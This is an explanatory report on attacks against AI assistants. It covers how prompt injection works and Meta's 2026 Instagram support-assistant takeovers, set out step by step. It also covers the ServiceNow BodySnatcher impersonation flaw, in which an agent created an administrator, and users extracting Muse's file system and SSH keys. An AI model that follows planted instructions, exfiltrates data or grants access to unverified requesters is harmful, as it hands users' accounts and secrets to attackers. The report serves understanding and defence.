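# Security Risks of AI Assistants and the Attacks on Meta's AI

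## How an AI assistant becomes a target

An AI assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues, to answer requests in ordinary language. The first widely used assistants could only write answers. Many now also have access to accounts and data, so they can reset passwords, read mail, browse the web or change software. An AI agent is an assistant that carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, email or a command line.

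This access makes assistants worth attacking. An attacker who wants access to a customer's account can target the company's assistant instead of the customer or the company's staff. In 2026, attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers*. In cases like this, it is often hard for outsiders to tell whether someone persuaded the model to do harm or an ordinary security check was missing. A company can add a missing check in ordinary code, but efforts to make a model harder to persuade are much less certain to succeed.

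### The path of one request

Suppose the user of an email assistant types "Summarise today's mail and send Ana the time of the meeting". The company that runs the assistant, its operator, has written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions about the assistant's job, rules and tools. Users normally do not see it. The assistant's software fetches the day's emails, then joins the system prompt, the user's message and the emails, in that order, into one long text for the model to continue.

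According to the documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a language model from 2024, special markers divide the model's text into messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool result. In one example, the user asks the model to solve a cubic equation. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request for ordinary software to execute. Here it is a single line that names the calculator Wolfram Alpha and gives the equation. Meta notes that the model itself "does not execute the call". A separate program, the executor, runs the calculation and adds the result to the text under the tool role. The model then continues the text with an answer for the user. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a similar format, with a fifth role for the developer who builds a product on the model. An agent repeats this loop many times, and each result becomes part of the text for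 the next step.

Different people can write the system prompt, the user message and the content the assistant retrieves. Only the operator writes the system prompt, so an outsider mainly benefits from reading it to learn the assistant's rules and tools. Any user can write a user message, and on a public support page anyone can be a user. An attacker can use the message to ask the model to break its rules or, if the model has tools, to use them in the attacker's favour. Retrieved content has the most possible authors, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. This text also enters someone else's session, where the assistant works with that person's access.

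The model's output can do damage even without a tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let planted instructions put an invisible image into the model's answers. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so when the app loaded the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker's server. Security specialists call this kind of data theft exfiltration.

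A tool call turns a model's text into an action. An attacker wants to control the content of the call, such as the recipient of a message or the name of an account. The executor is ordinary software and can check a call before acting on it. If it carries out every well-formed call, an attacker who controls the model's output in effect has direct access to the tools. David C warned of this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written on behalf of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out.

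### Instructions and data in one stream

The operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses them to compute which token is likely to come next. The markers that label the source of each part are tokens too. Developers train models to give the operator's rules, known as the system prompt, priority over the user's message and to treat tool results, such as a retrieved email, as information only. But this is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it. That leaves room for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text whose author had no authority to give them.

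Databases have had a related problem. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a badly written web shop might paste a customer's search text straight into a command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL can then add their own command, for example to list every other customer's address. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value, never as a command.

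The US standards institute NIST (2025) says the flaw in language model applications is similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C agrees that the two look alike but considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests to experienced web developers that a fix like the parameterised query exists. No such fix exists for current language models, and he thinks there may never be one. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text as data, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

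Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a passage's style can affect how a model represents its role more than the role markers do. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. They then tested the classifier on a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user. The measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles and 70% where it showed the most.

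Training helps against familiar attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, plain planted commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. When the planted text imitated a more trusted role, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. A good score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. An agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds while working, such as the documentation of a tool it is about to use. Data can also mislead an agent without containing instructions. If a tool's description includes examples with a wrong address, the model may copy that address into its own calls.

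### Terms for attacks and checks

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Getting a person, or by extension an AI assistant, to grant something by persuasion or pretence | A caller poses as an employee who has lost a phone and asks the help desk for a new password |
| Direct prompt injection | Prompt injection that the user types | A customer tells a shop's chatbot that its discount limit no longer applies, and the chatbot grants 90% off |
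| Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection that hides in content the model reads | A job applicant adds invisible text to a CV, telling the recruiter's assistant to approve it |
| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model break the rules it should follow, whether these come from training or from the operator | A user presents a forbidden question as part of a role-play, and the model answers it |
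| Authentication | Checking who someone is | A website asks for a password |
| Authorisation | Checking whether that person may do what they ask | A bank shows a customer her own account and refuses to show her the neighbour's |

The CV example comes from David C. Sources differ on what counts as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, someone other than the user and the AI, which excludes direct injection. NIST includes both direct and indirect injection and treats a jailbreak as one form of attack by the user. The categories overlap, since a user can inject an instruction to jailbreak a model, and can do so with a story that would also work on a person.

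Authentication and authorisation are separate checks, and a system can get one right and the other wrong. Neither needs a language model. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code or a security key, which makes it harder to pose as someone else. But if authorisation is missing, a correctly logged-in user can still reach another person's data.

### The confused deputy

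Programs were misusing their permissions on behalf of strangers long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem and illustrated it with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the company had given it permission to write to files in that directory.

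The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging information had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

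Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and had no way to keep them apart. The company first let the compiler switch explicitly between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them.

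An assistant that can change customers' accounts is in the same position as the compiler. Its operator lets it change the email address on any account, because any customer may need that service. A stranger could open a chat and ask it to change the address on someone else's account. If the account software checks only whether the assistant may change addresses, and nothing checks whether the person in the chat owns the account, the change goes through, just as the write to the billing file did.

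The user at Tymshare entered a file name in an ordinary field, and no persuasion was involved. An assistant can fail in the same way without prompt injection. SecurityWeek called the Instagram takeovers a classic confused deputy, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought they hardly counted as prompt injection.

David C argues that language models are a worse kind of deputy than the compiler because they are "inherently confusable", so developers can reduce the risk but cannot remove it. This is convincing about the model, but it does not extend to the account software, which can require proof of ownership before it changes anything, however plausible the user's story in the chat.

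### Four ways in

An attack on an AI system is different from an attack that someone carries out with one. A criminal who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails is using it as a tool, and the victims are the people who receive the emails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, also separates the security of agents from their use in cyberattacks. Some jailbreaks are both kinds of attack, because the user breaks a model's rules to get help with a crime elsewhere. An attacker can target the assistant itself in four ways.

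The simplest attack is to ask the assistant directly. This requires only what NIST calls query access, which may be no more than a chat window. The attacker may try a jailbreak or a false story, or may simply make the request and find that nothing blocks it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the assistant with a human support worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker or make threats, and the employer has to expect that some of them will succeed, so other software limits the refunds.

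An attacker who cannot talk to the assistant, or who wants to reach someone else's data through it, can plant text in an email, a web page or a shared document that the assistant will read. The victim is often the assistant's own user. OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks of this kind increasingly resemble social engineering. In one that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, an email disguised as a friendly follow-up about a restructuring claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Such an attack needs a way to influence the system (which OpenAI calls a source) and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to an outsider (a sink). If planted text gets into the assistant's stored memory,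 the assistant may keep acting on it long after the conversation ends, which the Frontier Model Forum calls memory poisoning.

Other attacks exploit the software around the model: the page that displays its answers, the tools, the executor, or the computer that runs them. They often also use planted text. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the Chinese assistant DeepSeek in which an uploaded file led the model to output a script that ran in the victim's browser. The script stole the token that kept the victim logged in, which let the attacker take over the account. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many commands that could send data to unknown addresses needed a human's approval, but ping, which tests a network connection, did not. Instructions in a code file could therefore use ping to send out secret keys without approval. Both attacks used planted text, but they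 also depended on a conventional mistake that a programmer could fix without changing the model.

An attacker may also only want information that the assistant knows or stores, such as the system prompt, documents supplied by the operator, or fragments of the training data. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of models and datasets. Users can also obtain long passages from documents that the operator meant the model only to summarise, simply by asking for them. Some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, but they could also attribute an address to the wrong person. Information that a chatbot appears to leak may therefore be real, garbled or invented, and the chatbot's own statements cannot establish which.

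## The Instagram account takeovers through Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to accept an email address they controlled. They did not need the owner's password, mailbox or phone. Many reporters wrote that the hackers had tricked the chatbot. Meta replied that the assistant had worked as designed and that, because of a bug, other software had failed to compare email addresses. The public evidence fits a missing check better than a tricked chatbot, but some of it concerns steps that Meta's explanation does not cover.

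### Why Meta automated account recovery

Account recovery lets people back into accounts they can no longer log in to. It is hard to secure because these people have often lost the things that would prove who they are, such as a password, a phone or an old email address. A company has to ask for enough proof to stop thieves, but not so much that real owners stay locked out.

Many of Meta's users were already locked out of their accounts. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed in a US federal court that September, accused Meta of doing nothing for people who lost their accounts to hackers. It blamed layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 that had severely reduced the customer support team. It also cited a letter from state attorneys general, who reported that complaints about account takeovers had grown by 270% to 740% in one year. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but Meta conceded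 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that support "hasn't always met expectations".

In that announcement, on December 4, 2025, Meta introduced a single support hub for both apps and said it was testing an AI assistant that could help recover an account, at first only on Facebook. Meta had also improved the recovery process so that its systems were better at recognising a user's usual devices and locations, and users could now send a selfie video as further proof of identity. The company reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% in relative terms that year.

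Meta began rolling out the assistant worldwide on March 19, 2026. Meta (2026) promised that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish", typically respond within five seconds and carry out some requests itself, including password resets. These actions were available on Facebook and planned for Instagram, and Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also listed them as "coming soon to Instagram". Separately, Meta had already begun to offer the assistant on both apps to people who could not log in, in selected cases in the US and Canada. The attacks on Instagram probably went through this early version.

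Meta also said in the March announcement that its AI system had stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, followed by a new password and changes to the profile. The attackers on Instagram had an easy way to avoid showing a new location.

### The attack, step by step

Hackers posted videos and screenshots of their method on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels. Koebler (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described them on June 1 for the technology site 404 Media. On the same day, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot*, did so for TechCrunch. Their reports give this sequence:

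1. The attacker picked a username and turned on a VPN, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. They set it to the region where the account's owner seemed to live.
2. They started a password reset for the account, asked for more help and chose to chat with the AI assistant.
3. They gave the assistant the username and an email address of their own, and asked it to link the address to the account.
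4. The assistant sent an eight-digit code to that address.
5. The attacker typed the code into the chat and received a way to reset the password.
6. They chose a new password and logged in, which could lock the owner out.

In one video, the attacker used a few short sentences to ask the assistant to add the new address, give the username, promise to send the code and say thank you. According to SecurityWeek, other attackers pretended that they had been hacked or had lost their old address. The mailbox in the video was open to the public, so Franceschi-Bicchierai was able to check it for TechCrunch and found that the code had arrived.

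The code made the exchange look like a security check. A code sent to an address the owner registered earlier tests whether the person can read the owner's email. This code went to an address the attacker had just typed in, so a correct answer showed only that the attacker could read their own email. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told SecurityWeek that the bot had "verified nothing about who was asking".

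Sources disagree about the role of location. MacRumors (2026) concluded that Meta appeared to verify ownership by location. Franceschi-Bicchierai wrote only that attackers used the VPN to avoid triggering Instagram's automated protections, a more cautious reading that is enough to explain the videos. In either case, a VPN defeated the measure, and attackers did not have to work out the right location themselves. Koebler saw text files on Telegram that paired desirable usernames with cities. According to a message with one of the files, the exploit worked on only some of the names.

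Sometimes the assistant also asked for a selfie. SecurityWeek reported that attackers then submitted AI-altered photos of the victim. The CyberSec Guru's *The Meta AI exploit*, a blog post with few named sources, describes video clips made from public Instagram pictures. If these reports are right, some attackers got past an identity check, which is a different weakness from the one Meta later described.

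### The stolen accounts and the trade in usernames

The most visible victims were public figures and institutions. In late May, hackers used the Obama White House's Instagram account, inactive since January 2017, to post insults against President Trump and a claim that the White House was under Shiite control, according to the New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). Hackers also took over the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, and used it to compare the war in Iran with the Vietnam War. Other victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong.

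The Obama account became the usual example in news coverage, but it is the least certain one. Meta confirmed that the account was hacked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, but disputed that the hackers took it through the assistant, according to TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026).

Other attackers wanted the usernames. Instagram's earliest users claimed the shortest and simplest names, such as common first names and country names. Collectors call these "OG" names, for "original", and pay well for them. Thieves used to get them by sending the owner a fake login page, taking over the owner's phone number or bribing staff at telecom companies. In one Telegram message that Koebler quotes, a buyer asked for names of one to four letters, or real words, with a price for each.

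Two estimates of what the stolen usernames were worth are hard to trust because neither comes from a documented sale. The hackers told their Telegram audience that the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The CyberSec Guru valued just two names, @hey and @jowo, at over a million. Isaac and Tan had better evidence of the trade's size. Internal Meta documents showed that the attackers had taken over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames, about one in six of the accounts that Meta thought they had entered. Changing the name on a stolen account presumably frees the old name for a buyer.

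### How many accounts, and since when

US states require companies to report data breaches that affect their residents. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17, 2026 as the start of the breach and May 31 as the day it was discovered. It reports 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska about 37 users there, describes how Meta counted affected users. Meta included users if someone had reset their password through the support tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably entered the account. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of these logins may have come from the rightful owners. An owner who had forgotten a password and gave the tool a new email address could leave the same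 traces as a thief. SecurityWeek applied the same caution to the total of 20,225.

The figure is an upper bound on takeovers of this kind, not on all accounts whose password an attacker reset. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, and attackers breached 20,000 of them. In the other 14,000 cases, two-factor authentication may have stopped the attacker, or nobody may have used the reset.

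It is also unclear whether the total is national or worldwide. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a US figure, but the entry in Maine doesn't limit it to the US. Maine and Nebraska have about 1% of the US population, but their 67 victims make up only 0.3% of the total. This could be because many victims lived abroad, though victims could also have clustered in other states.

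The start date conflicts with what hackers wrote at the time. Koebler found that one Telegram account had posted about the flaw at the end of March, and that its channel later described the exploits as "quietly working for months". Neowin's *People are using prompt injection to trick Meta's AI* dates the first use to February but does not name a source. Versions of the New York Times report also differ. The syndicated text puts the discovery by hackers in May, while a photo caption beside it and the excerpt in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* put it in March.

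March is the best supported of these dates because it matches a post that Koebler could date. A small group may have used the method quietly before instructions spread across several channels on May 31, the date given by Krebs on Security. If the group had already succeeded in March, Meta's start date is too late and its count may leave out the earliest victims. But the early attempts may have failed or used a different weakness. Even by Meta's dates, the misuse lasted 44 days, and the company discovered it on the day the instructions became widely available.

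### Codes, links and second factors

Meta writes that a thief with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers behind the Telegram video also said their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication. People who advertise an exploit have a reason to exaggerate its reach, so this admission is some evidence that the limit was real.

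Neowin and The CyberSec Guru reported the opposite, that the attack worked despite two-factor authentication. SecurityWeek also reported this in its first article and called it inexplicable. The most specific case is in Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, in which Wong reported losing a secondary account with a four-letter name even though it had two-factor authentication.

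The reports may conflict partly because people meant different things by a hacked account. A reset changes the password whether or not the owner uses a second factor, so an owner whose password stopped working, or who received a string of reset emails, could conclude that two-factor authentication had failed. This does not explain the loss of Wong's secondary account. The thief may have used another method, and The CyberSec Guru describes several that were circulating in the same period, with little evidence for any of them. Two-factor authentication probably stopped this attack in most cases. If it did not, Meta's total is too low, because it excludes accounts with a second factor.

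Sources also differ on what the attacker received. Franceschi-Bicchierai describes a code that the attacker typed into the chat, which then showed a button for resetting the password. Neowin and Meta describe a reset link sent by email. Koebler describes both, first the code and then a reset email, so the shorter versions may each have left out a step. The difference hardly matters to the account's owner, because in every version the code or link goes to the attacker's email address.

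Meta's explanation differs from what the videos show. In the videos, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account. In its letter, Meta describes someone requesting a password reset and supplying an address that does not belong to the account, but does not mention linking. Meta may have simplified what happened, or the assistant may have taken an additional step that Meta did not describe.

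### A persuaded model or a missing check

Neowin and The Decoder both called the attack prompt injection. The Decoder reasoned that a language model cannot reliably separate a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots and human support staff are both eager to help, and that an attacker can persuade or trick either of them. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic but expected many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class". He considers chatbots too untrustworthy for account recovery.

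Meta's explanation is much narrower. According to the letter to Nebraska, the tool "functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate code path meant that the system did not check whether the address in the request matched the one on the account. It therefore sent reset links to unknown addresses instead of rejecting the requests. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told The New York Times that the AI agent was not the cause and that internal checks had failed in the back end, the software behind the chat that looks up accounts and changes them.

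The message in the video contains hardly any persuasion, so it does not fit well with the idea of a tricked chatbot, although that idea does explain why the attack ran through a conversation. The only false statement in the message is that the account belongs to the writer. The message uses no role-play or invented authority, and it does not try to override the operator's rules. Meta had built the tool to help people who were locked out, and an honest owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might have typed the same words. Willison (2026) therefore blamed the system's design, because Meta had given the chatbot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process".

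A missing comparison explains why such a plain request worked. It also fits how quickly Meta responded, since the company stopped the attack by switching off a piece of software and did not have to retrain a model. Strangers copied the method easily, but this is weaker evidence of a missing comparison, because some jailbreaks also work for anyone who pastes them into a chat.

Outsiders cannot be certain whether the model was supposed to judge account ownership, because Meta's code, the assistant's system prompt and the record of its tool calls are not among the published evidence. That evidence consists of the videos, the screenshots, the mailbox that TechCrunch checked, Meta's letters and a few lines from internal documents. If the designers left checking ownership entirely to the back end, the model made no judgement that an attacker could influence, and "functioned as intended" is a fair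 description. If the system prompt told the model to ask for proof first, and the model often skipped that step, then the model failed too. Meta had a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation. Isaac and Tan report that around the time of the disclosure it was launching an AI agent that other businesses could use for customer service.

The missing check would have mattered no matter how suspicious the model was. In the chat, the model receives a username, an email address and a claim of ownership. An owner and a thief can type the same words and appear to be in the same city, so the model cannot tell them apart from the text. It could refuse both, which would make the tool useless, or it could ask for evidence, which other software would have to compare with Meta's records. Anyone who reached the faulty code without using the chat could have obtained a reset link even if the model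 was cautious.

Suppose instead that any false story gets past the model, but the back end sends reset links only to addresses the owner registered earlier. When a thief requests a link, it goes to the owner, who gets an unwanted email but keeps the account. The takeovers therefore resemble Hardy's confused deputy more than a failure of judgement.

Schneier's objection still applies to people who have lost access to their registered email address. They would fail a strict check that the address they give matches the registered one, although they are among those who most need account recovery. The Decoder suggests confirming requests through the original address or notifying a device that Meta has already verified, but this helps only owners who still have access to one of them. Other owners need something like the selfie check, in which a person or program has to decide whether the evidence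 is real. The reports of altered selfies concern this decision, which fixing the email check would not improve.

### Meta's response

According to its letter, Meta acted on Sunday, May 31, the day it discovered the flaw. It disabled the support tool, which took the faulty code path out of use, and cancelled all reset links sent through it. It put every account that might be affected behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told the users to choose new passwords. On Monday, Stone said the issue "has already been fixed".

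On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts. TechCrunch found members of a Telegram channel who were offering usernames for sale and claimed they could still exploit the assistant, but it warned that nobody could be sure the same technique had caused all the losses. Android Authority reported a claim from another channel that Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button and that programs could still reach the assistant behind it. This claim contradicts Meta's letter, and neither side published proof. Koebler, however, had seen several hacking channels report on Monday that the exploit no longer worked.

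Late complaints do not prove that the vulnerability still existed, because owners may notice a theft days afterwards and thieves can go on selling usernames they stole earlier. By Monday, Meta had stopped the attack by switching the tool off, but "fixed" was too strong a word for this. In its June 5 letter, Meta still listed repairing the email check as a task to complete before relaunching the tool.

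The shutdown was also limited. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote, Meta's staff agreed to pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave all products running. Other ways to reach the assistant stayed open. Meta promised the state authorities a comprehensive review of similar recovery processes on all its platforms.

In the first days of June, some victims received emails about suspicious activity. The formal notices are dated June 19 in Maine's records, almost three weeks after the discovery. Meta did not offer identity theft protection. It wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. The accounts could contain private messages, birth dates, phone numbers and connections to other services. Users who lost an account told Koebler that they had no way to reach a human about the problem.

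Meta filed legally required disclosures with state attorneys general, including those of California and Vermont, according to ClaimDepot. These disclosures contain no findings by a regulator. *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a ClassActionU web page aimed at potential clients, discusses a possible lawsuit. The page shows that lawyers are interested, but it is not a court filing.

### An email address as identity at ServiceNow

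In January 2026, a few months before the Instagram attacks, the software security company AppOmni disclosed a similar weakness in ServiceNow's platform, as reported in Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026). Employees of large organisations use the platform to order equipment, report technical problems and look up internal information. AppOmni found that an outsider could impersonate any user with only that person's email address. It named the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

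ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside services such as Slack, and the software has to identify both the service and the person behind each message. ServiceNow had added new connections for AI agents that did both badly. They identified the service by a fixed secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any organisation with these connections. They identified the person by the email address in the message, and the software treated the sender as the owner of that address without asking for a password or a second factor.

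Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the flaw, thought the impersonation alone would have done little damage. An attacker could send a misleading message to a human support worker in an administrator's name, but the reply would go to an address the attacker did not control. The risk became severe because the same method also gave an attacker access to AI agents. Costello found an internal routine that would start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run. One of them, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to its customers, could create records in any table of the database.

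In the demonstration, Costello used a message in an administrator's name to instruct this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator. He put both instructions in one message because the second step required the new user's identification number, which the agent could see but the attacker could not. After a password reset, the attacker could log in as the new administrator and access almost everything the organisation stored on the platform.

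The surrounding software had already labeled the order as coming from an administrator, and it was an order that an administrator could give, so the attacker did not need to persuade the agent with a false story. A more cautious model might have paused over a second administrator account, but it could not have detected that the sender was an impostor.

Both companies accepted an email address without proof that the person controlled the right mailbox. The Instagram attackers supplied their own address, and the software did not detect that it didn't belong to the account. At ServiceNow, an attacker would have needed only to know and supply the victim's address. Many people know a colleague's or a customer's email address, so supplying the address that identifies an account does not prove that the person owns it.

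The outcomes were very different. AppOmni reported the flaw privately on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow repaired it a week later and also removed the powerful example agent. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public database of flaws, lists no exploitation. AppOmni sells protection against this kind of problem, which is a reason to discount its description of BodySnatcher as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far. Its technical account is detailed, though, and ServiceNow credited Costello with the discovery. AppOmni warns that the repair covers only this instance, and that customers can recreate the problem by configuring their own connections with weak identity checks or leaving unused agents active.

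## What people got out of Meta's Muse agent by asking

Meta launched Muse in the US on September 8, 2026, just over three months after it switched off the Instagram recovery chat. Muse is a personal AI agent that can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and haggle with sellers, and it keeps working after its user closes the app. By mid-November people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, Reuters reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026).

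In those ten weeks, two users obtained Muse's internal files by asking for them, and security researchers found thousands of links to other people's shared chats. Some Meta employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts after one received two bank balances during a chat about fishing. None of this required breaking into a machine. It is less clear which of these events were security failures, and whether all of them happened as the headlines suggested.

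### A separate computer for each user

*How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Sheasha (2026), a Meta engineer and vice president, gives the fullest account of Muse's design. Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers with its own storage, browser and Linux operating system. It holds the user's files and the credentials for any service the user connects, such as an email account. Some data leaves the virtual machine because Meta needs it to run the language model and monitor the system.

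Meta divided each virtual machine into two parts. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in an isolated area called the runtime cell. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only limited rights outside it, and the operating system blocks some kinds of request from the cell. The safety software runs outside the cell because the agent has to read untrusted emails and web pages. Part of that software uses separate models to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and other threats.

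A program called Sentinel controls Muse's connection to the outside world. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. It also promises that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them, because they stay in secure storage even if the user types them into Muse's browser. An attacker with full control of the model's output therefore couldn't get a password from it.

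Users decide how much access Muse gets to each service, such as whether it can only read their email or also send messages. Muse is supposed to check with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start approving by reflex, so Muse can carry out less risky tasks that the user has already authorised. This is a reasonable compromise, but a user may not see a request when it matters.

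At Instagram, the software behind the assistant carried out requests that it should first have checked against Meta's records. With Muse, Meta assumed from the start that an attacker might mislead the model, and it put checks in ordinary software around the model. These checks mainly limit what the agent can do to the outside world. They are less suited to judging whether Muse's messages to its own user are true, or whether it is wise to disclose something the user has allowed Muse to disclose.

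### The exported file system

In September 2026, Peter James asked Muse to archive the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive account, and it did. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), a post on the blog of the software product Mouse, gives the size of the download as about 2.7 GB, or 6.8 GB unpacked. Muse's message gave the download size as 2.86 GB, and James could not explain the difference. The two figures agree if James's is in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal ones.

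The archive appeared to contain the whole file system of the Linux environment that Meta had assigned to James's session. Besides ordinary system files, it held about 20 internal guides on subjects such as payments, credentials, data handling and browser use. Roughly 68 folders contained "skills", which combine written instructions for the agent with the code it needs for a task or an outside service. James also found Muse's memory, stored as plain text, and 113 records of subagents, helpers that handled parts of Muse's work. Two configuration files listed services that Meta had not yet connected, including Slack and Dropbox.

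The files James obtained are unlikely to be invented, as a chatbot's apparent leaks can be, because a language model does not make up gigabytes of system software. Another user, Jonny L. Saunders, also got Muse to provide its file system that month, so James's result was not a one-off error.

One of Muse's messages contained a claim about escaping from the container, the closed-off area in which the agent runs. James called the claim unverified and said he had not demonstrated an escape. Meta says it keeps files like the ones he lists inside the runtime cell, so Muse could have collected them without crossing any boundary. The files included scripts for building and starting the cell, but James did not think they proved anything about Meta's systems outside his own environment.

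The most worrying items were SSH key files, which can let a person or program log in to another computer without a password. James did not establish whether the keys were active or what they gave access to. He reported his findings through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, and contacted several employees. He did not publish the archive, the keys or the logs.

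If Sentinel works as Meta describes, it must have let the archive through, either under a permission James had already given or after asking him. Neither would be surprising, because James owned the account, had asked for the upload, and had connected the storage that received the files. He used no jailbreak or false story. He was concerned that internal files and sensitive material could leave through an ordinary conversation.

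Meta responded by making the export easier rather than closing this route. That is consistent with the launch material, in which Sheasha calls the virtual machine "your own dedicated computer in the cloud". If the computer and its contents belong to the user, it makes sense for Meta to provide a proper way to copy the files. Whether the SSH keys should have been among those files is still an open question.

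### When extracting instructions is a security failure

The harm depends on what the files contain and who receives them. Suppose a shop puts a staff discount code in its chatbot's system prompt. Any customer who extracts the prompt can use the code, so the shop loses money. Its mistake was to store a secret where the model could repeat it. If the prompt contains only rules about tone and refunds, and other software enforces the refund limit, a customer gains nothing by reading it.

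The seriousness of James's case also depends on what his keys open. If they open only his own virtual machine, they gave him access he already had. If they open one of Meta's servers or another customer's machine, the export was a serious breach, and Meta would have to replace the keys and find out who else had copied them.

The same archive would also be far more harmful if a stranger obtained it, because the memory files and subagent records describe what one user wants, owns and has asked Muse to do. James was entitled to that information about himself, but an attacker might hide an instruction in an email to try to make Muse upload the archive to their own storage. Sentinel would then have to detect that the owner had not asked for the upload, although the files and the method were the same.

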